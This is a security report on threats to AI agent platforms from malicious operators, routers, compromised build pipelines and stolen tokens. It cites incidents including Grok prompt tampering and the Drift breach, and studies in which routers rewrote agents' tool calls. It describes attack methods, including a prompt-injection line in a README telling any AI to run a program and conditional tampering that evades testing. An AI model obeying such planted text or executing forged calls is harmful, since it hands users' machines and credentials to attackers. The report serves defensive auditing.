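# Securing AI agent platforms against malicious operators and compromised build pipelines

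## What an agent platform consists of and who could subvert it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through actions such as reading files, running commands and calling online services. It uses the result of each step to decide what to do next. Coding assistants that edit and test software are one example. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), a report on a workshop of industry and academic researchers, defines an agent for security purposes as a compound system of connected elements, at least one of them a language model. By that definition, an agent's security depends on its parts, which different companies may run, and on the links between them.

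An agent platform is the software and services that run an agent: the program that calls the model, and the agent's instructions, tools, credentials and records. An operator is anyone who runs the platform, or one of its services, and can change how it behaves. Anyone running, buying or auditing a platform needs to know which operators could turn it against its users. That depends on what passes between the platform's parts and who can read or alter it along the way.

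### The agent loop

The agent software, the program at the centre of the platform, runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a developer's own machine. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of tools with a description and an input format for each, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the current working directory. It sends all of this to a server that runs the model. The response contains either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as a shell command to run in a given folder. The software runs any command it receives, appends the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop ends when a response contains a message and no tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of calls.

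Codex sends the whole conversation with each request rather than relying on the server to remember earlier requests, though the software condenses the history when it grows too long. Anyone who can read a late request can therefore also read the files and command outputs from earlier steps.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the loop. An agent is a pair (Core, 𝒯), where 𝒯 is the set of tools it may use and Core is the language model, treated as a function. Core takes the transcript so far, *h*, and returns text *y* and a set of tool calls (*t*, *x*), where *t* names a tool and *x* is its input. Running a call produces a result *r*, which the software adds to *h* before the next step. Someone inside the platform could interfere at every symbol, for example by substituting a different model for Core, editing *h*, changing *x*, inventing *r*, or showing the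 user a different *y*.

The model only produces text. The agent software opens files and starts processes, and it usually has more powers than the task needs. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to organise a project's experimental results and write a summary. On an ordinary operating system, the agent's process often also gets general powers to read files, use the network and start other programs, and anyone who controls its tool calls can use those powers.

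### The parts and who runs them

Agent software runs either on the user's machine, as Codex CLI does, or on the servers of a company that offers the agent as a service. Grigor and colleagues observe that people could in principle host their own agents but mostly choose a third party for convenience. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of how to trace agents to their owners, reports that the operator of a hosted agent usually controls the prompts, tools, runtime and surrounding infrastructure, and sends model calls to an outside vendor, which logs them against an account.

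That vendor is the model provider. Some platforms have no outside provider. For example, according to InfoQ (2026), Codex CLI works with any model behind the same interface, including open models on the user's own hardware.

A router, a service that forwards requests, may sit between the agent and the provider. Developers use routers to manage keys, cut costs, switch between models and fall back on another provider when one fails. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for each request a router authenticates the caller, picks an account with a provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the answer and counts the tokens for billing. A developer can add a router by changing one address in the agent's configuration.

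Some tools are built into the agent software. Others come from tool servers, which are programs or remote services that offer tools to agents, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing the AI Agent* that such a server lists each tool with a name, a natural-language description and an input format, and that the model receives the description as trusted context, so the server's owner can use it to steer the model. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task. People often install skills written by strangers.

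Users find tool servers, skills and ordinary code packages in registries, which are public catalogues such as npm and PyPI. *MalTool* (2026) describes the simplest attack through a registry, in which an attacker writes a malicious tool, uploads it and waits for users to install it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work in which one bad entry in a shared skill registry spreads to every deployment that installs community skills automatically. The survey also counts dozens of Python packages that a typical agent framework depends on. Each package, like the agent software itself, has its own maintainers and its own build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a published release.

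One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI publishes Codex CLI and also sells access to the models it calls.

### Hashes, signatures and encryption in transit

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single byte of the file gives a different string. Nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash, so a user who knows the right hash can check whether a download is the expected file. The hash doesn't show who made the file or whether it is safe.

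A digital signature ties a file or message to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and without the secret key nobody can forge one. A signature on code identifies its publisher but, as Grigor and colleagues point out, does not prove that the output a user later receives came from that code.

Encryption in transit, usually Transport Layer Security (TLS), stops outsiders from reading or altering data on its way between two machines. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, notes in RFC 9421 (2024) that TLS guarantees integrity and authenticity only over a single connection. A router ends the agent's connection and opens a new one to the provider, so the data is in plain text inside the router even though both connections are encrypted.

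Signatures could close that gap if the provider signed its responses and the agent software checked them. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces such a cryptographic check between the client and the model.

### Following one request

Suppose a developer has a coding agent on a laptop and has configured it to use a router. The agent has one tool server for the company's issue tracker, running on someone else's machine, and one skill for the company's build system. The developer types "fix the failing build".

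The agent software adds its instructions and tool list to those words and sends everything to the router, which decrypts the request, attaches a provider credential and forwards it. The model's response is a call to run the build and read the errors, which travels back through the router and runs on the laptop. The next request contains the build output, including any password or key that the build script printed. The response is a call to install a missing package, so the laptop downloads the package from the npm registry and its code becomes part of the build. The build passes on the next run, and the developer gets a message that it succeeded.

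Xie and colleagues illustrate almost this case in a figure, where the machine hosting an ordinary router can read and rewrite the prompt, the install command, the API key and the response. The table covers the other parties in the same way.

| Party | Reads the request in plain text | Can change | Authority behind the resulting command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever runs the agent software (here the developer, on a hosted platform its operator) | Yes, all of it | Instructions, tool calls, results and the messages the user reads | The developer's account; on a hosted platform, whatever credentials users have handed over |
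| Publisher of the agent software, and anyone in its build pipeline | Not normally, but an altered release could send it out | Anything the agent software does | The developer's account |
| Router operator | Yes, including credentials in the traffic | The request and the response, with its tool calls | The developer's account |
| Model provider | Yes | The system message, the model that answers, the response and its tool calls | The developer's account |
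| Remote tool server | Only the inputs of calls to its own tools | Its tool descriptions and its results | The server's own, plus any access the developer gave it |
| Tool server installed on the laptop | The same inputs, and any file the account can open | Descriptions, results and files on the laptop | The developer's account |
| Author of the skill | No, unless the skill contains code that collects it | Instructions the model receives, and any scripts in the skill | The developer's account |
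| Registry, or the maintainer of a package in it | No, only which package the laptop fetched | The package that arrives | The developer's account |
| Network carriers between these machines | No | Nothing without detection, though they can delay or cut the connection | None |

The main finding in the table is that the last column hardly varies. A tool call from a coding agent carries the developer's own authority, as Xie and colleagues put it, and nothing on the laptop shows whether the model wrote the call or somebody rewrote it afterwards. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network addresses, narrows that authority. Codex applies one to its own shell tool, but according to Bolin it does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. The sandbox is also part of the agent software, so it offers no protection against whoever controls that software.

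### Attackers inside the platform

A malicious operator can use any access listed in its row of the table. Grigor and colleagues call this party the host and treat it as their main adversary. They assume it can replace models, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, and reveal only the results that suit it.

An intruder who breaks into an honest operator's systems is as dangerous to users as a malicious operator, because the intruder gains the operator's access. In an audit, however, an honest operator will probably help and hand over its records, though the intruder may have edited them, while a malicious operator can falsify its records beforehand.

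An intermediary, such as the owner of a router, may have no relationship with the user beyond offering a low price and an address to paste into a configuration file. Liu and colleagues found that 9 of the 428 routers they tested inserted malicious code into responses.

The remaining attacker alters the software before anyone installs it, by taking over a maintainer's account, publishing a package under a name easily mistaken for a popular one, or tampering with a build pipeline. This attacker can gain the position of any of the others. Yang and colleagues note that compromising a widely used gateway library can put malicious code in the path of every request. A router with an honest operator then becomes a hostile intermediary, and the operator may not know.

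### The outsider who plants text

Most research on agent security concerns prompt injection, in which an outsider who controls no part of the platform writes text for the agent to read. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey, gives an example close to the failing build. A user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's README file telling any AI that reads it to download and run a program. The model may treat the line as an instruction and carry it out with the agent's shell tool. The table leaves out such outsiders because they can only add text to *h* and hope that the model acts on it.

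Defences against prompt injection increasingly check each tool call against a fixed rule before it runs, which blocks forbidden calls whatever the model has read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, Progent, on a small open model. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, at 2.6%. The paper calls this one small-scale data point, but the result still counts in favour of the approach.

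These figures assume an honest platform. Narisetty and colleagues describe a standard threat model in which the attacker controls some outside text and knows how the defence works, but does not control the model's weights or the layer that enforces the rules, and the system prompt is trusted. Similarly, in *AgentSecBench* (2026) the attacker cannot edit the system prompt or the defence's code, and in *AgentVisor* (2026) the attacker cannot touch the agent, its tools or the environment it runs in. *AgentArmor* (2025) makes the reason for trusting the platform explicit by defining the defender as the system operator or application provider. Dehghantanha assumes a "well-intentioned but not fully security-savvy" developer and lists a malicious insider as a possibility, but mostly does not address deliberate sabotage.

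An operator defending its own deployment can sensibly assume that the operator is trustworthy, but a customer or auditor of someone else's platform needs to find out whether that is true. A malicious operator can disable or rewrite the rule, or put its own instructions in the system prompt, where the defence will label them trustworthy and let them through.

Stronger designs have the same limit. AgenticOS, Zhao and colleagues' proposed operating system, is meant to stay secure even when an attacker fully controls the agent's process, but it relies on a trusted management plane to supply policies and human approvals. Asking a person to approve each action does not solve the problem either. *I-HITL* (2026), a study of human approval, considers a setting where everything the person sends to an outside service must pass through the platform, so a corrupted platform could display one action and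 submit another.

The rule still gives some protection against a router, because a check on the developer's laptop runs after the router has finished with the response and can refuse a forbidden command. It will not catch a rewritten command that looks permissible. Xie and colleagues mention replacing a package with a similarly named malicious one, which gets past a rule that checks only the download address.

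Work that does treat the platform as hostile still has to trust something else. Xie and colleagues distrust the router's operator but assume that the model provider is honest and the security hardware is sound. Grigor and colleagues distrust the host but assume that the outside services it calls behave as specified. An auditor also has to trust some parties, and should write down which ones.

### The auditor's first task

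Before testing anything, the auditor should draw this table for the platform. The practical way is to follow one real request from the user's keyboard to the final message and note each machine where an encrypted connection ends, since whoever runs that machine can read and change what passes through. The auditor should then add the parts that never handle the request but determine what happens to it: the agent software's publisher and build pipeline, the packages it depends on, the skills, and the tool servers, with a note of whether each runs locally or elsewhere and which credentials it holds.

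*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller template, an inventory that covers models, prompts, tools, skills, knowledge sources, code and stored memory and records attributes such as their source, integrity and permissions. An ordinary software bill of materials, the component list that many suppliers already provide, is a useful start but leaves much of this out. Li and colleagues find that it helps with only one of the six questions they want an audit to answer, where a risk entered the system, and then only partly.

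Each entry also needs a note of how the auditor learned it. Much of the information will come from the operator, and Nichols and colleagues warn that logs may not match what an agent did, or that someone may have altered them before anyone checks. A router address that the auditor found by watching the laptop's network traffic is better evidence than the same address in a vendor's diagram, so the table should record which source it came from.

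## What a platform's operator can do and what its users can see

The operator of a hosted agent platform keeps the activity records and designs the page where users read them. Users see the agent's messages, which the operator can alter, and the changes that appear in the accounts and files where the agent works. The changes are better evidence because another company often keeps a record of them. A user's chance of detecting abuse depends mostly on whether it leaves evidence somewhere the operator does not control.

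### The operator's powers

An operator has to read its users' data to run the agent, and it can easily keep an extra copy on its own servers. Neither act leaves a trace that a user could find. A user can put a realistic but worthless password in a document the agent will read, and set up an alert for when someone tries it. The alert would show that someone with access to the document used the password, but not who. An operator that only reads the documents, or trains a model on them, would not trigger the alert.

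The operator also writes the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the agent software places before the user's words, and can change it for everyone or for a single customer. Users can see only the effect on the agent's behaviour, which they will probably miss unless the difference is large or other users see it too. If the operator told an agent to favour one supplier when comparing products, the result would look like the model's own judgement.

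Some companies publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, credits xAI with regularly releasing the full prompts of its Grok chatbot and lists no such transparency for Google DeepMind or Meta. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these prompts, describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes them for its chat products, but xAI still listed its Grok prompts in a public GitHub repository in 2026. Publication lets outsiders read the prompts a company says it uses, but they have no way to confirm that the service uses them.

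Users also have difficulty detecting a substituted model. The operator chooses which model answers and writes the model name shown on the screen. To check for a cheaper substitute, a user would need separate access to the genuine model and enough matched requests to compare the answers statistically. This is difficult on a hosted agent because the user cannot see the full request and so cannot repeat it elsewhere. If the operator buys its model from an outside provider, the provider's bill shows which model answered, but the bill goes to the operator. Relays between an agent and its model can make the same swap.

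Whether users can see a change to an agent's tools or permissions depends on who enforces the limit. The operator enforces a setting such as "ask me before sending email", and the user cannot inspect the code behind it. Changes are easier to see when an outside service enforces the limit, because an agent that needs access to a new part of the user's account normally has to send the user back to that service for consent. A user who granted full access at the start will never see a second request.

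Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a stricter rule for delegated authority. If a user with permissions *A* delegates to an agent with permissions *B*, which delegates to a second agent with permissions *C*, the second agent may do only what all three sets allow (*A* ∩ *B* ∩ *C*), and expired permissions do not count. The rule limits the damage a faulty agent can do but, like the rules that block prompt injection, does not constrain the operator that enforces it. Users can get some of the same protection by granting narrow permissions at the outside service, where the operator cannot widen them alone.

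Those permissions usually take the form of an OAuth token, a string that lets one service act in a user's account on another without the user's password. An operator that stores the token can use it at any time, without involving the agent. The outside service logs the access under the platform's name, so misuse looks much like the agent's normal work. To notice misuse, the user has to be able to read the outside service's log, check it, and know roughly what the agent should have been doing.

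Finally, the operator can edit its records or leave things out of them. Leaving things out is easier because there is no false entry to keep consistent with the rest. Users can detect either only if someone finds another record that contradicts the operator's version, such as an email in a sent folder with no matching tool call in the agent's history.

### Four ways an operator becomes a threat

The available evidence and the useful safeguards depend on how the operator became dangerous.

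An operator may be malicious from the start. It will not admit this, so the evidence has to come from outsiders who test the service. The nine routers that Liu and colleagues found inserting malicious code are the nearest example so far in this report, but an outside test cannot distinguish a dishonest owner from an intruder in an honest owner's systems.

An operator may also change through sale or coercion. A buyer acquires the stored data and tokens along with the company, and users who trusted the old owner may learn of the sale only from the news. Coercion is even harder to see, because an authority that orders an operator to hand over data may also forbid it to tell anyone. An auditor can ask which governments could give the operator such an order, and whether the contract requires notice before a change of ownership. Even when the buyer means no harm, a sale can expose users to weaknesses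 in the buyer's security. Salesloft, a sales software company, acquired Drift, a chat agent that businesses put on their websites, the year before intruders stole Drift customers' tokens, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. Salesloft said the break-in started with its own GitHub account.

The third route is an insider. In May 2025 Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed xAI's review process for prompts. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, stop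 employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

xAI did not name the person, print the altered text or explain how the change passed review. The promise about employees implies an insider, but outsiders cannot rule out a change that somebody senior approved. Grok also posted that a "rogue employee" was responsible. That is no evidence at all, since a chatbot has no special knowledge of what happened inside the company that runs it.

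This was the second such episode. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said then, in a post that Willison reproduces, that an employee had thought a change would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation. So one employee could alter the prompt alone in February, and the review that should have prevented this failed in May.

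Publishing the system prompts did not fix the problem either. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt that included an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history of the published prompts for that text and did not find it. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he suggested that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. The omission may have been careless, but it left the public record without the instruction that reviewers would have wanted to see. Users caught all three changes through Grok's replies, which were extreme and largely public, so strangers could compare them. A company whose private agent received a subtler instruction would have no outside replies to compare with its own.

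The fourth route is compromise from outside, and the theft from Drift is the best documented example. Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support tickets, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. According to Salesloft, as reported by The Record, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop, a security news site, noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

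*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), an advisory from Google's threat analysts, reports that the theft of customer data lasted from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves exported data in bulk and then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys that would let them into other systems. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

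CyberScoop reported Google's estimate that the theft had potentially affected more than 700 organisations, and Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. By September 2025, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's estimate could be low, because the company later found that integrations with services other than Salesforce were also exposed, and its investigators had identified one possible victim that may already have stopped using Drift.

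Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and Drift customer, published a timeline of what happened in its own Salesforce account:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The intruder logs in with a stolen Drift credential |
| 17 August | The intruder copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft cuts Drift's connections to Salesforce and posts a notice on its website, but Cloudflare does not yet know that it is a victim |
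| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own affected customers |

Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no suspicious use of them. Although the job had been deleted, its investigators reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues also report that the deletions did not affect the logs. The evidence was available to Cloudflare from 12 August, but it began investigating only after a vendor told it to look.

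A 2026 case followed much the same course. Context.ai ran a service in which AI agents built documents and acted in users' other accounts. The company says in its *Security Update* (2026) that in March it stopped an intruder in its Amazon systems, hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike and informed one affected customer. On 19 April, based partly on information from the web hosting company Vercel, it announced that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. A Vercel employee had signed up for the service with a work account and clicked "Allow All".

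Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over that employee's Google account, moved from there into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted settings that customers had stored, which can include keys and passwords. Vercel warns that the compromise of the tool may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the start of the attack to about February, when password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Context.ai says its business customers were unaffected because their version runs on their own systems.

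Companies report compromises more often than they admit to deliberate malice. xAI, Salesloft and Context.ai each blamed an insider or an intruder, and each had a reason to disclose the incident, because the effects were already public or customers had to replace their credentials. An operator that deliberately cheats its users has a reason to stay silent, so the scarcity of admissions is weak evidence that malice is rare.

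### Whether contracts, audits and reputation are enough

Most buyers rely on a contract, an auditor's certificate and the vendor's reputation, and there is a serious argument that these suffice for a large vendor. If a vendor could gain *g* from abusing a customer's data, but would be caught with probability *p* and then lose *L* in damages and lost business, the abuse is profitable only if *g* > *pL*. For a company with thousands of business customers, *L* is enormous, and one customer's data is rarely worth much by comparison. Several employees would probably have to take part or keep quiet. Large vendors can also afford security staff, and large customers can negotiate rights to audit and to early notice.

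Some responses to the Drift theft fit this argument. Salesloft hired the Google-owned incident response firm Mandiant and took Drift offline. Google revoked the tokens behind the affected mailboxes. Cloudflare, which is accountable to its own customers, apologised and published a timeline with times given to the second.

This argument is weak when *p*, the probability of detection, is close to zero, because the size of the loss *L* then hardly matters. Malicious code in a response leaves evidence on the user's machine, but reading a customer's files or adjusting one customer's prompt leaves almost none. The argument also assumes that whoever commits the abuse bears the loss, but an intruder bears none of it and a disgruntled employee only a little. A contract can make the vendor pay afterwards, but it cannot make a leaked key secret again. Holding tokens for hundreds of companies also makes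 a vendor a more attractive target.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that the audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms today, and that the audited system usually generates the evidence, so even an honest auditor can sign off on a false log.

When the operator is a large vendor, contracts and reputation protect buyers reasonably well against management deciding to do something customers would notice. They protect much less against insiders, intruders or secret reading of customer data. Against those threats, buyers do better to limit what the operator holds and to collect evidence the operator cannot rewrite.

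### Grading evidence by who controls it

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. *P* measures the auditor's independence, and *E* measures the evidence by the strongest adversary that could not alter it undetected. The table gives the *P* and *E* grades.

| Grade | Who audits (*P*) | What the auditor relies on (*E*) | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
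| 0 | The agent or its operators | The agent's own account | Anyone, including the agent |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Logs that the operator or provider keeps | The operator or provider |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | Signed records, with a fingerprint of the log lodged with an outside witness | A provider that writes a false entry in the first place |
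| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | Records from software whose identity the hardware attests | An attacker who breaks the hardware's protection |

The third scale, *S*, measures how much the auditor's model, prompts and tools differ from those of the system under audit, because two agents built on the same model tend to miss the same things. An auditor using the same ones scores 0, and one using a different vendor's model and tools scores 2. If either side will not disclose what it runs, the score cannot exceed 1.

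The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose an operator pays an outside firm, which uses another vendor's tools to review the operator's own log. The audit scores *P* = 2, *S* = 2 and *E* = 1, so its grade is 1. Replacing the firm with a regulator's appointee raises *P* to 3 but leaves the grade at 1. If the operator instead signs its records and lodges fingerprints of them with an outside witness, *E* rises to 2. The grade then rises to 2, the minimum Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest for high-risk uses, even though the operator still pays the auditor.

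They also give a formula for the chance that an audit catches and reports a fault of type *f* that the agent itself missed:

detection = *d*(*P*) × *c*(*S*, *f*) × [*E* ≥ *e*(*f*)]

Here *d* is the probability that the auditor reports what it finds, and *c* is the probability that its tools detect the fault. The bracket equals 1 if the evidence reaches *e*(*f*), the grade needed to reveal that fault, and 0 otherwise. If an operator rewrites its log afterwards, the needed grade is 2, and a simple check at that grade exposes the change, so *c* is 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander set *d* at 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for a paid outside firm and 1 for a regulator's appointee. Those are also the chances of catching the rewritten log with witnessed records, but with the operator's own log the chance is zero for all three.

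The percentages are assumed rather than measured from real auditors. The zero doesn't depend on them, because an auditor who sees only the rewritten log has nothing to compare it with. The minimum rule is more disputable because it treats a 2 on one scale as equal to a 2 on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that splitting a level on one scale would change grades even if the audit stayed the same. A report should therefore give all three scores, not only the lowest.

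The scale has no obvious place for an ordinary log kept by another company, which is the kind of record that helped in the Drift case. Salesforce's log was neither signed nor witnessed, so a literal reading of the rubric would give it a 1. But Drift's operator, Salesloft, could not rewrite the log, so it was strong evidence against Salesloft, though it would have been weak evidence in a dispute with Salesforce. For each record, the auditor should ask who could have altered it and whether that party is the one under suspicion.

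Even a record that nobody has altered can mislead if it is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the company's tool. A signature on such a reading would be valid even though the reading covered only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what set of events it came from, and what it leaves out and why.

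An auditor can look for gaps in the operator's history by comparing it with outside logs. If Salesforce's log shows forty visits from the agent's token and the operator's history shows thirty-eight tool calls, the operator has to explain the other two visits. The same comparison works for emails, code changes and payments. The model provider's usage records can also reveal a substituted model if the provider sends them straight to the auditor. No outside record shows what the operator reads or keeps on its own servers, so buyers' main protection there is to send less data or to run the platform on their own machines, as Context.ai's business customers did.

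## Checking the services between the agent and its model

The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, so the router's operator can read every prompt, credential and tool call. The agent also cannot tell whether the router changed or replaced the provider's response. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a response *r* into the explanation that the developer reads and the tool call that the agent software runs. The software receives *r̃* = ρ(*q*, *h*, *r*), where *q* is the request, *h* is the conversation so far and ρ is whatever the router does to responses. If the router is honest, *r̃* equals *r*, but a dishonest router can change the tool call and leave the explanation alone, so the session still looks normal to the developer.

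The client software has no copy of the original response *r* to compare with the response it receives, *r̃*. An altered response has the right format and arrives over a valid connection from the expected address. Repeating the request does little to reveal tampering, because models often answer the same request differently and the second answer comes back through the same router. Stricter connection checks confirm only that the client has reached the router it chose.

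A request may also pass through more than one router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives an example from the study by Liu and colleagues. A developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from a larger aggregator, which uses the routing service OpenRouter, which sends the request to the company hosting the model. All four can read and change the traffic, but the developer's settings show only the first. An honest reseller can therefore deliver a response that somebody further up the chain has altered.

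### Nine routers that inserted code

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, who worked from the full paper, the researchers registered an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox. The agent's tasks produced ordinary shell commands, package installs and file edits. The researchers executed every tool call that came back and monitored the sandbox for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. An analysis agent then sorted the suspicious runs into benign, potentially malicious and confirmed malicious.

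The researchers also passed monitored keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and a monitored private key for an Ethereum wallet through the routers to see whether anyone would use them. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* calls these keys canary credentials.

| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
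| Inserted it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Planted AWS credential later used | 0 | 17 |
| Planted Ethereum wallet emptied | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. These counts are minimums because the definitions are strict. A router counted as inserting code only if it changed a tool call to run a command or install a package that an attacker controlled. A credential counted only if AWS activity followed from it. An operator who stored the keys for later, or who wanted only the customers' source code, would not be counted as malicious. The use of a planted key also doesn't identify who stole it.

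The paid sample is too small to show whether paying makes a router safer. One in 28 paid routers is 3.6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%, which includes the 2% found among the free routers.

Two of the nine routers misbehaved only under certain conditions. One inserted nothing until it had handled 50 requests, and the other acted only in sessions that ran commands without asking the user, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. A buyer who sent either router ten test questions would have found nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues concluded that no test of a fixed length can guarantee that a router is benign, and that other routers in their sample may also misbehave under conditions that their tasks never met.

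### Resold access and stolen keys

Customers use routers for convenience and sometimes to get access in regions where a provider does not sell. Some of the cheapest access comes from theft. In August 2026, Business Standard reported on "token jacking", a term used by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Thieves collect long-lived keys for AI services and resell the computing power through intermediaries known as "transfer stations", often at a steep discount. Unit 42 had found companies that lost millions of dollars in charges before discovering the theft. Developer accounts are attractive targets because companies often give them high spending limits and broad permissions to encourage experiments.

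Liu and colleagues studied the supply side of this market by deliberately leaking one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Strangers ran 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 through the key. The traffic included more than seven Codex sessions, at least one of which exposed several credentials. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of resellers had used the key. In any of those cases, developers who thought they had bought model access were sending their work through a stranger's account.

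In a second experiment the researchers set up decoy routers, some running vulnerable software on 20 domains and others with weak passwords on 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other people then built the decoys into working services, and users' agent traffic began to arrive. The decoys served about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions, which came from 398 projects or machines. In 401 of those sessions, or 91%, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so anyone controlling a decoy could have used the simplest kind of tampering to run code on those developers' machines.

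These users were not a random sample of developers, and people who choose bargain routers may be more careless than most. Even so, the decoys show how a customer's traffic can pass through a compromised router the customer didn't choose. A buyer can ask a reseller whose accounts it uses and which other routers the traffic crosses, but usually has no way to check the answer except through the reseller's own records.

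A low price is a weak warning sign, because bulk discounts and promotions also lower prices. Buyers of stolen access can lose the service without notice when the real owner cancels the key.

### What safeguards on the client can stop

Liu and colleagues mostly measured what routers did, while Fu and colleagues measured what happens on the developer's side when a router tampers with a response. They built a test system called SIDEL and used it to test four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They recorded normal sessions on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports, then replayed each session with one response altered at a randomly chosen step. Replaying kept everything else the same, so any difference came from the alteration.

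The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and compromising the software supply chain. They tested each call on three tasks, giving 1,200 runs per configuration. They also tested four levels of concealment. The router replaced the whole response with the malicious call at the first level, added the call to the genuine response at the second, also rewrote the explanation to match at the third, and regenerated the whole response at the fourth so that the insertion was not visible.

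None of the agents blocked any malicious calls at any level. This is to be expected of agents set to run every call without asking, but ten configurations across the four agents, some of them more restrictive, also blocked nothing. Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, and the forged call did not come from the model. Some agents can have a model review commands before they run, but those review requests went through the same router.

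The 0% shows that developers can't rely on the results of the work to warn them. It does not show that an attentive developer would miss the change, because the tests did not include Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks a person for approval. In a further test with Claude Code, tampering reduced the share of tasks completed by 0.9 percentage points with two of the models and by about 7 points with the other two, and it lengthened sessions by an average of 0.3 to 2.1 steps. A developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would probably notice nothing.

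Fu and colleagues then tested two safeguards on Claude Code. The first was an allowlist, which lets a command run only if every web domain and package it names is on an approved list. The second was a review by a separate model, which they connected directly to its provider so that the router could not alter the verdict. The table gives the share of malicious calls that each safeguard blocked at the four levels. Its last column gives the share of blocked calls that were harmless.

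| Safeguard | Response replaced | Call added | Explanation rewritten | Response regenerated | Harmless calls among those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
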